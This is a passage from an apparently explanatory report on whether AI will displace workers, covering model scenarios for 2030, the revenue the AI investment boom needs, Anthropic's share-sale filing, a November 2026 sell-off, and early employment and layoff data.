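All three scenarios start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those.

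Multiplying the assumptions together shows how much work people lose on balance:

tasks lost = tasks affected × how often AI is in use × share that replaces × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

In the substantial scenario, people lose 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.25), or about 7 per cent, of the tasks they did before. In the extreme scenario they lose 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 1, or 27 per cent, and in the modest one they lose 1 per cent. AI does seven to eight times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but people lose 27 times as many tasks because the scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces workers and how many new tasks appear.

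When AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms want fewer cognitive workers. Low enough pay could keep those workers employed, but Korinek and colleagues assume that pay moves only halfway to that level each year, so firms lay people off. Meanwhile the economy produces more, which raises demand for the work AI can't do. A construction firm that gets its designs and permits faster can start more buildings and needs more builders. Wages rise in those occupations, and some of the displaced cognitive workers move into them.

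Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have difficulty moving into other kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues estimate from past American data that an unemployed cognitive worker's search for a job outside the cognitive occupations is only 17 per cent as effective as a search by someone who already belongs to those other occupations. They use this rate in their modest scenario and lower it to 8 per cent in the substantial scenario and 4 per cent in the extreme one, on the grounds that switching gets harder when many people try it at once. Unemployment is higher when cognitive occupations lay off workers faster than other occupations can hire them.

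The results for 2030 are as follows. GDP and wages are compared with an economy without AI, in which both would have grown anyway.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
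| Wages, cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages, other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of all tasks, but unemployment rises by less than one percentage point. The method that Sanders's staff used would have produced an estimate of tens of millions of lost jobs from a similar score.

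In this model, unemployment reaches the 10 to 20 per cent that Amodei warned about only in the extreme scenario. That scenario assumes that by 2030 AI does 30 per cent of the economy's work, nine-tenths of it without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people. Even then, nearly four-fifths of today's cognitive jobs remain.

The overall rate of 11.9 per cent may look low beside 17.9 per cent for cognitive workers, who are the majority. To see where it comes from, take a labour force of 100 people. Before AI, about 60 of them have cognitive jobs, 36 have other jobs and 4 are looking for work. By 2030 cognitive employment has fallen by 21.5 per cent, to about 47. If 17.9 per cent of the cognitive group are unemployed, that is another 10.3 people, so the group has 57.4 members. The other occupations then account for 42.6 people. The paper's totals imply that about 3.8 per cent of them are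 unemployed, down from 5.4 per cent, because employers there are hiring. The overall rate is therefore

0.574 × 17.9% + 0.426 × 3.8% ≈ 10.3% + 1.6% = 11.9%.

Using the cognitive group's present share of jobs, 62.4 per cent, would give 12.6 per cent, which is too high because some people have left the group by 2030. In the same calculation, 13 cognitive jobs disappear, and about 4 of the displaced workers have moved to other work while the other 8 or 9 are still unemployed.

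Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because the labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by about a third. All of the extra income goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive workers' lost income.

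### What the scenarios depend on

Unemployment is a poor measure of the harm, and a party that promised to judge AI by the unemployment rate could call a large fall in pay a success. Korinek and colleagues ran the extreme scenario again with the same technology but different speeds of wage adjustment. When wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers was only 2.6 per cent, but their pay was 42 per cent lower than without AI. When wages adjusted very slowly, 24 per cent of cognitive workers were unemployed, and pay in cognitive jobs was slightly higher than without AI.

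The results also depend on how quickly investors can add data centres, machines and other capital. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and less of the gain reaches workers. In the extreme scenario, the average wage under the main assumption is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI, but it is 9.2 per cent lower than without AI if capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns.

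Less capable AI is not necessarily better for workers. In one variant, Korinek and colleagues combined the abilities and use of AI from the substantial scenario with the more disruptive assumptions of the extreme one, and made capital scarce. GDP rose by 7.2 per cent, but workers' total income fell. Making up the cognitive workers' losses would have taken 84 per cent of the gain in GDP, leaving little for anyone else. Economists call this "so-so" automation, which saves employers enough to replace workers but does not make the country much richer. It resembles the cheap chatbot therapist that Blix and Glimmer fear, and it would be harder to compensate for than a technology that worked very well.

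The model leaves out a good deal that could make things worse. As Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points out, it omits the possibility that people who lose their jobs will spend less and so put others out of work. The Ad Hoc Committee feared that spiral in 1964. The model also assumes that a displaced programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage at once, although displaced workers in past studies took losses of 10 to 20 per cent. Its division of workers into two groups is also crude. Anthropic's guide suggests nursing as a refuge for displaced programmers, but the paper counts nurses as cognitive workers.

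Some outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. The public seems to be in between. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how long displaced workers will search for a job. When they ran the answers through the model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario. The respondents did not forecast unemployment themselves, so the result doesn't measure what they expect to happen to jobs.

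### New tasks, slow adoption and rising demand

Economists who doubt the replacement claim usually point to the work that technology creates. For example, a nurse whose software sorts incoming patients may have to check its accuracy. According to research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that Korinek and colleagues use, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but made up for only about half of them over the next thirty years. The modest scenario assumes that the more recent rate continues. The extreme scenario assumes that new tasks for people stop appearing, which is unprecedented.

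Adoption could also be slower than the scenarios assume. Late in 2025, only 18 per cent of American firms used AI, and many of those used it for only a few tasks. The extreme scenario requires AI use to rise from 10 to 60 per cent of the tasks it can affect in three and a half years. Most earlier technologies spread far more slowly, although people have adopted chatbots unusually fast.

The objection about demand is the hardest to settle. Korinek and colleagues assume that when AI helps people do a task more cheaply, demand grows enough to re-employ half of the labour saved. Published estimates of how strongly demand responds vary widely. At the high end, demand would grow more than enough to re-employ everyone, and the occupations that use AI most would gain jobs. Some of the outside reviewers suspected this would happen and questioned whether these occupations would shrink at all.

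All of these objections draw on experience with machines that could do only some tasks. If AI became a general substitute for labour, as Amodei described it in January 2026, the objections would be much weaker. AI could do the new tasks too, and when customers bought more, a firm could run more copies of the software instead of hiring. Firms might also adopt AI faster, because they would not need to redesign their work around a system that could take instructions and use the same programs as the employee it replaced, though somebody would still have to answer for its mistakes. People could still find work by accepting less pay, but they would be competing with something that gets cheaper every year.

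The reply is sound if AI is that general, but it weakens with every task that still needs a person. If a job has one such task, demand for that task can keep people employed, and it may pay better as the rest of the work gets cheaper. McCrory calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and found, Lichtenberg reports, that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the federal database. That finding describes how people used Claude up to mid-2026, and the models have improved since. It is stronger evidence that AI was not yet a general substitute for workers than that it will not become one.

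Physical work is the largest remaining gap. Fortune (2025) reported that two Anthropic researchers warned of a "pretty terrible decade" in which AI automates office jobs within a few years while robotics lags behind. In the extreme scenario, that lag leaves jobs open to displaced office workers and raises wages outside the cognitive occupations by a third. With capable robots, workers would face competition for those jobs too. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model, which is largely why they do not project beyond 2030.

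## How the investment boom links the two claims

The overhype claim and the replacement claim both depend on whether AI companies can earn back what they are spending, even though the claims sound like opposites. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, so wages are an obvious source of money for a company that needs enormous new revenue. If AI takes over a large share of paid work, employers can pay for it out of the wages they save. If it doesn't, AI companies must find customers for something else, and if they can't, the boom is a bubble. Many people who predict a crash are therefore also predicting that AI will not replace enough workers soon enough.

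### The revenue the boom needs

*Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an article in the left-wing American magazine In These Times, reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle are on course to make more than $800 billion in capital investments in 2026. For the first time, this spending will exceed the cash their businesses bring in. The article cites a calculation, published by The Economist in November 2026, that AI would need to bring in about $3 trillion a year by 2030 for investors to earn a conventional return. That is nearly a fifth of everything American employers pay their workers, and the boom would have to "lay claim to almost a tenth of today's rich-world wages".

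The Economist's *Whether office workers will actually use artificial intelligence* gave an earlier and rougher estimate of $2.5 trillion a year by the end of the decade, compared with about $150 billion at the time. To reach either figure, revenue would have to more than double every year for four years. For comparison, all the listed technology companies in the United States had revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. So far, software developers have taken up AI far more than other office workers.

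Other estimates are lower, partly because they use a less demanding target. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The AI Economics Don't Add Up*, thinks the largest AI companies need at least $1 trillion a year to break even, and more likely $1.5 trillion. He doubts they can get it, because most users could manage with cheap models. At 50 cents for enough text to fill about 75 twenty-page papers, $1 trillion would buy 150 trillion papers. That is far more than people would want, but the example assumes that customers buy only text at the lowest price. A company that uses AI to run its accounts would pay more and would compare the price with the cost of an accountant.

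An Arab News opinion article, *The real question about the world’s AI future*, starts from share prices instead of construction costs and estimates what 11 leading firms and business units would have to earn by 2036 to justify their present valuations. With ordinary profit margins and 65 per cent of the new sales abroad, they would need about $2.4 trillion a year in additional foreign revenue, roughly the value of all American goods exports. On those assumptions, most of the wages that pay for the boom would be earned outside the United States, whose voters are now arguing about it.

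### Anthropic's share-sale filing

Companies that sell shares to the public usually estimate their total addressable market, the revenue they would have if they captured every possible sale. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to register its share sale. The filing implied a market of $40 trillion a year, In These Times reports. Anthropic based this figure on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers, which it derived largely from data on wages and other labour income. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (2026) also ties the figure to the work that knowledge workers produce.

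Two months earlier, when the expected figure was $30 trillion, the venture capitalist Alex Brunicki explained the reasoning in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026). Older business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them. If Claude can do a piece of work from start to finish, the market for Claude is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Anthropic was counting work done worldwide, and global GDP is about $120 trillion. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the figure absurd because he compared it with American GDP alone, which is $32.5 trillion.

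A company's market estimate can be far larger than the sales it expects. In 2019 Uber put its market at $6 trillion by valuing every mile that people travel by car or public transport. Anthropic reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is half a per cent of $40 trillion. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the larger number as a mission statement and build their own models, while small investors may take it at face value.

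Anthropic's debts to its suppliers are less speculative. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power and had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. In These Times cites a Financial Times analysis that it needs revenue of $600 billion a year to give investors a 20 per cent return on their capital. That is nearly nine times its present rate and three times its reported ambition for 2030.

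In September 2025, Cory Doctorow agreed that the seven AI companies making up a third of the stock market had "no way to become profitable" (*The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, 2025). Anthropic was not yet listed, but its revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit (Armstrong, *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, 2026). It returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. An AI company can evidently make money for a few months, but it is unclear whether it can do so for long enough to honour $895 billion of commitments.

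### From revenue to displaced wages

The revenue target does not tell us how much work people would lose. That depends on what customers buy and how cheap it is. Let R be yearly revenue from AI, s the share of it that customers pay for AI that replaces workers, and k the price of that AI as a fraction of the wages it saves. If software does the work of a clerk on $50,000 for $10,000, k is 0.2, and each dollar the AI company earns removes five dollars of wages. Customers spend sR on replacing labour, so

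wages displaced = sR / k.

The table applies this to The Economist's $3 trillion. The values of s and k are illustrations, not estimates.

| Illustration | s | k | Wages displaced per year | Part of rich-world wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers mostly buy new services | 0.2 | 0.5 | $1.2 trillion | almost 4% |
| Half of sales replace workers, at half the wage | 0.5 | 0.5 | $3 trillion | almost 10% |
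| Most sales replace workers, very cheaply | 0.8 | 0.2 | $12 trillion | almost 40% |

Marin Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, calculates that $2.5 trillion of revenue would displace either 25 million or 250 million jobs, depending on how much of AI's value the AI companies keep. That is $100,000 of revenue per job in the first case and $10,000 in the second. Displacement therefore differs by a factor of ten for the same revenue, and perhaps the same return for investors. These estimates are based on wages for the work AI takes over, and some of the workers would find other jobs.

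Evidence about k comes from Anthropic's filing, in which, Armstrong reports, the company says each new model cuts the cost of a task by 25 to 45 per cent. If customers got the full saving, three releases would reduce the price of a task to between 17 and 42 per cent of its original level. For AI companies to earn the same revenue from replacement, AI would then have to displace 2.4 to 6 times as much in wages. The average price may fall more slowly, however, because each model can also do harder tasks that better-paid people used to do.

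Evidence about s is harder to find. Among Anthropic's business users, the top 5 per cent spend about $1,500 a month, mainly on its programming tool, while those who don't use the tool spend less than $75. A programmer with an $18,000-a-year AI bill still has a job, so this looks like spending on a tool. But the employer may have paid the bill by not hiring a junior colleague, in which case some of it counts as replacement. In *The Economics of AI Scale*, the investment firm PIMCO makes a case for a low s, arguing that market valuations assume AI will create new ideas and products as well as make old industries more efficient.

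In These Times concludes that the industry needs something close to the extreme scenario in Anthropic's own economic study. The arithmetic does not require that much displacement. In the first illustration, AI takes over less than 4 per cent of wages, while in the study's middle scenario people lose about 7 per cent of their tasks. The middle scenario would only just be enough for investors, though. It raises GDP by 8.3 per cent, or about $2.7 trillion at the current size of the American economy. The other rich countries' combined wage bill is about as large as America's, so proportional gains there would bring the total to $5.4 trillion, and AI companies would need revenue equal to more than half of that.

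### Four ways the boom could turn out

The investment may or may not pay off, and job losses may be large or small. All four combinations are possible, and each would leave a government with different problems.

If the investment pays off and displacement is large, Anthropic's market estimate will have been roughly right. Shareholders will do well, and many office workers will lose their jobs or take lower pay. The replacement claim will have proved correct, and a government could tax the large profits.

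The investment could also pay off with little displacement if customers mainly buy services that nobody provided them before. Optimists point to the internet. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that its effect on the economy would be no greater than the fax machine's. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls the prediction and lists what followed, including more efficient supply chains and large gains to people who shop online. The example is only partly reassuring for investors, because shoppers kept much of that gain and AI companies need paying customers.

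If the investment fails and AI displaces few workers, the overhype claim is right, but people still lose their jobs. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, considers what would happen if American share prices fell from about 40 times earnings to 30, slightly above their long-run average. Prices would drop by a quarter. Households own about $40 trillion in shares, so they would lose about $10 trillion and spend less. AI investment would shrink too, and In These Times cites some estimates that it has driven about half of recent economic growth.

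People arguing in public tend to overlook the remaining combination, in which investors lose their money and AI replaces workers anyway. The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose AI takes over work worth $3 trillion in wages, but competition pushes the price of that work down to a tenth of those wages. AI companies would then earn only $300 billion a year from replacing workers, a fraction of what they need. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, the economist Brad DeLong expects no one to make a great fortune selling access to language models, because nothing stops a rival from offering something nearly as good. He compares this to the airline business, but admits that he once made the same argument about Google and Facebook and was badly wrong.

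*gbtw's Shortform*, a comment on an internet forum, calls the combination of the two claims a "contorted" story in which AI replaces most office workers, the AI companies earn nothing, and all the gains go to the chipmaker Nvidia. But the gains could instead go to the firms that use the AI, or to their customers through lower prices, as the benefits of cheap flights largely have.

A bust could even speed up the replacement of workers. When a company that borrowed to build a data centre fails, the new owner may buy the building for much less than it cost and can then charge less for computing. *The Cost of Abundance*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Hunchfox (2026), forecasts such a bust. In this forecast, companies spend about $3.8 trillion between 2023 and 2030, most of it unprofitably, and some data centres sell for well below their construction cost. The AI keeps running, and employers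 hire fewer beginners. Hunchfox presents this as a guess, not as evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

But AI hardware is less durable than the fibre-optic cable that survived WorldCom. PIMCO notes that the equipment loses value fast and that owners have to keep replacing it. Models also become outdated quickly. Armstrong reports that models more than six months old brought in less than 20 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. After a severe crash, employers might have cheap access to the models of that year but wait a long time for better ones. The number of jobs lost would then depend on what those models could already do.

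For a government, this may be the worst of the four. It would face a financial crisis and displaced office workers at the same time, and a tax on AI companies' profits would raise little because those companies would make little profit. The money would go to ordinary businesses that had cut their payrolls.

### Warnings that are also sales pitches

AI companies' warnings about job loss are hard to trust because the companies could earn revenue by replacing paid workers. When Dario Amodei says that AI may eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, he is also telling investors that Anthropic's product can do the work of many salaried people. Anthropic published its three economic scenarios two months before it went public. In These Times argues that outlandish forecasts like the most extreme of these scenarios have fuelled the investment frenzy.

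Critics can end up spreading the same message. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's account of its own power but presents the benefits as dangers. One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that assumed social media companies could steer people's behaviour as well as they told advertisers they could. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff meant their estimate of 97 million lost jobs as criticism of the technology companies, but a salesman could use it to persuade employers that they would save on salaries. Even the article in In These Times takes its most alarming numbers from Anthropic, though it describes a crash as far more likely.

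Politicians who repeat the AI industry's forecasts help it raise the money that would make those forecasts come true. But if they try to avoid this criti-hype by playing down what AI can do, they may leave workers unprepared.

Still, a speaker's interest in a claim does not make it false, and an AI company has conflicting interests. It wants investors to expect a vast market, but it does not want voters to demand a ban. Anthropic's own head of economics has reported no significant effect on American employment, a finding that does not help the company sell its products but may reassure legislators. Critics can attribute both the alarm and the reassurance to self-interest, so the motive does not help to decide which is true.

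The filing also does not fit the theory that alarm is simply marketing. Anthropic had more to gain from impressing investors in this document than in any other, yet Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) found that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the danger from AI. Bhaskar Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) complains that it contains little about the risks to anyone else. With investors, at least, the company emphasized what its models could do more than the harm they could cause. Talk of job loss may still work as marketing, because customers save money by replacing workers.

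Customers' spending is better evidence than the seller's claims. Anthropic's established business customers were paying about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, by the company's own measure. They clearly find the software useful, but the figure doesn't show whether they have replaced anyone with it.

### The sell-off of 5 November 2026

On Thursday 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, American shares had their worst day since President Trump's tariff announcement of April 2025. The S&P 500, an index of large companies, fell 4.4 per cent, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Nasdaq-100, which includes many of the biggest technology companies, fell 6.4 per cent and lost about $2.3 trillion in value. Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent and its rival AMD 17.3 per cent. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell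 9.8 per cent, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell between 2 and 4 per cent.

Investors were reacting at least partly to the elections, in which Democrats won and voters backed limits on data centres. They feared that the result could stall construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in building could put about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. But investors already doubted that the spending would pay off, and a rise in interest rates in late summer had made borrowing harder for smaller firms. CoreWeave's shares had fallen by half or more since early October.

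Share prices fell because investors thought voters might prevent the companies from building. Nothing in the day's news suggested that AI had stopped working or that workers had become safer from it. Economic figures released that Thursday were fairly good, with fewer Americans claiming unemployment benefits and productivity growing faster than economists had expected. People who expected a bubble to burst and people who expected AI to take office jobs could both feel vindicated that evening, because both forecasts could be right.

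The large companies recovered quickly. Over the week, Amazon's shares rose 7.9 per cent, Alphabet's 2.1 per cent and Microsoft's 1.7 per cent, according to Baker (2026), in *The beginning of the end of the AI bubble?*. CoreWeave's fell 15.4 per cent, Oracle's 11.2 per cent and Nvidia's 8.8 per cent. Oracle has borrowed heavily for data centres and has no large business outside AI to fall back on. Baker suggests that the voters may have helped the large companies by stopping them from spending too much on projects that would not pay. He concedes that this may assume financial markets are more rational than they are, and one week of prices would also fit other explanations.

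Baker thinks the election will have done the country a major service if it hastens the bubble's collapse. Savers who lose part of the $10 trillion in Bivens's example might disagree, and so might people who lose their jobs in the recession that could follow.

AI companies could still go public after the sell-off. Anthropic did so later in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized revenue. It had reportedly hoped for $2 trillion.

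## Why employment data and layoff announcements do not settle the dispute

Share prices reflect what investors expect AI to do, so employment records should be a better guide to whether it has displaced anyone yet. By late 2026, economists in several countries had examined these records, and most found no general loss of jobs. Several also found that employers were hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, but could not establish why.

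Headline employment figures can move in conflicting directions, and they do not show why employment changed. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall while jobs disappear if enough people stop looking.

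### How researchers look for an effect

Most studies rank occupations by their exposure to AI, then compare employment in the most and least exposed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A general slowdown should affect both groups, so a difference between them suggests that something about exposed work has changed.

AI may not be the cause of employment changes in the occupations exposed to it. These are mostly office jobs. They employ more graduates than other occupations, more of them allow people to work from home, and many of the jobs are in technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic. Interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

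To remove the effect of one of these causes, researchers compare occupations that it affects equally but that differ in exposure to AI. For example, they can check whether exposed jobs fell behind less exposed jobs that are equally sensitive to interest rates. The method works badly when no suitable comparison exists. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any of the least exposed fifth of American occupations, so researchers cannot find a graduate profession with very little exposure.

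### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows one set of ADP's clients, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using task ratings from the OpenAI research that Senator Sanders's staff also used.

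They found no sign of general displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Had it kept pace, it would have been higher by the following shortfall:

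1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19 per cent.

By the same measure the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups of jobs, not the share of jobs that young people lost. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations. By June 2026, there were about 6 fewer in those occupations and 4 more in the rest, so the total was only about 2 per cent lower. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a warehouse job instead, the exposed group shrinks and the comparison group grows, and both changes widen the gap. Young people still did worse than older workers, because employment grew in every older age group.

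The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both more and less exposed work, and the drop was no smaller where exposure was highest. Base pay grew at about the same rate in both groups, although the data leave out bonuses and share awards, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Critics of the first version, published in August 2025, offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations in their revision. The table shows how many percentage points lower young people's employment growth was in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth.

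| Adjustment | Gap at ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of graduates | 9 |
| All three together | 8 (could be chance) |

Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference, so the result is not just about programmers. Adjusting for education halved the gap. That adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the sort of knowledge people learn from textbooks. But the pandemic also disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties, and if employers are avoiding them for that reason, the smaller gap is closer to the truth.

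Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020, during the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline only reversed the earlier gain, returning exposed occupations to their 2018 and 2019 position by late 2022. The decline then continued even after interest rates had stabilised, whereas a correction of past overhiring should have stopped sooner.

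Evidence about how people use AI points more directly to AI as a cause. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a task or work through it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where users most often hand tasks over, but not in the same way in those where they mostly work alongside Claude. Interest rates and remote work are unlikely to produce that pattern.

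The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and jobs exposed to AI, and it excludes companies founded after January 2021. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate's margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

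### One paper, two headlines

The same paper received both reassuring and alarming coverage. GPA ran the headline *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). Politis ran *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* and began its article with the 19 per cent gap.

Each headline overstates a real finding. Payroll records contain only people who have jobs, so they cannot measure unemployment. They also cannot show that AI is "hitting" anyone, because occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many other ways. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the economists' own summary, includes both findings in its headline.

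Someone who thinks AI is overhyped can cite the growth in total employment, the effect of the education adjustment and the small gap in the government survey. The timing also supports their view. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found that hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain began to fall in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, and few firms could have reorganised around it by then.

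Someone who expects AI to replace workers can answer that the gap has kept widening, that it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks, and that beginners are the first to be affected. When the 2025 version appeared, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that he was "thinking about changing my mind again".

### France, Canada and Anthropic's own analysis

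The Banque de France study *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) describes a similar pattern. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In June 2026, the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* concluded that research could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the data covered only a short period and firms were making only modest use of AI.

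In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study published in November 2026 found little evidence that AI was responsible for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. An earlier paper from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. But it could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

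Canada's youth unemployment is worst among teenagers. By mid-2026, more than 20 per cent of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labour force had no job, according to Royer and Tapp's *The Weakest Link* (2026). Few teenagers write software or draft contracts for a living, so AI probably explains little of this. But Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* points out that the same Statistics Canada data show a large fall in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding, which is where one would look first for an effect of AI.

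In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, compared unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with unemployment among workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not worsened for the more exposed workers relative to the others, Lichtenberg reports, and McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

McCrory saw weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but his comparison could easily miss the people affected. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job is not counted as unemployed in any exposed group.

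The analysis suggests that the sudden job losses Dario Amodei has warned of had not begun by mid-2026. McCrory accepts that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation, though he does not expect this to happen soon.

### How much people use AI

A small effect on jobs is less surprising if most firms barely use AI. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share was 18 per cent in late 2025. Among computing and publishing firms, it is now above 60 per cent.

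Employees use AI more widely than these figures suggest, partly because a company with 50,000 staff counts as one business. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent said they used it every day. Financial results have been slower to appear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

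French firms report more use. In a survey of some 7,000 firms for the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that about two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, including those that were only experimenting. Of the firms using it, 31 per cent had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

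In a euro-area survey, by contrast, manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect their workforce to grow faster, according to the Banque de France (2026). That doesn't mean AI creates jobs, since a firm that is already growing has more money to spend on new software and more reason to hire.

Low use of AI is consistent with both claims. A sceptic will conclude that customers have tried AI and found it disappointing, while someone who expects mass replacement will say that job losses have not started because most employers have not yet started using AI.

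### What layoff announcements record

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that employers announce each month. Its count for November 2026 was 75,321, up 71 per cent on October and the highest for any November since 2022, as Blumenfeld reports in *Challenger Report* (2026). Employers attributed 28 per cent of these cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

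Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) counted 54,694 job cuts blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2025. The count for the same months of 2026 was 142,393, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report. Job cuts not blamed on AI fell by half between the two periods.

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
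| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

A speaker can therefore say truthfully that layoffs have fallen by 41 per cent or that layoffs due to AI have risen by 160 per cent. AI's share of layoffs quadrupled partly because the total shrank, and one reason for that was a 92 per cent drop in government cuts. If total layoffs had stayed at their 2025 level, AI cuts would have made up 12 per cent of them in 2026. Even 142,393 jobs is less than a tenth of one per cent of American employment.

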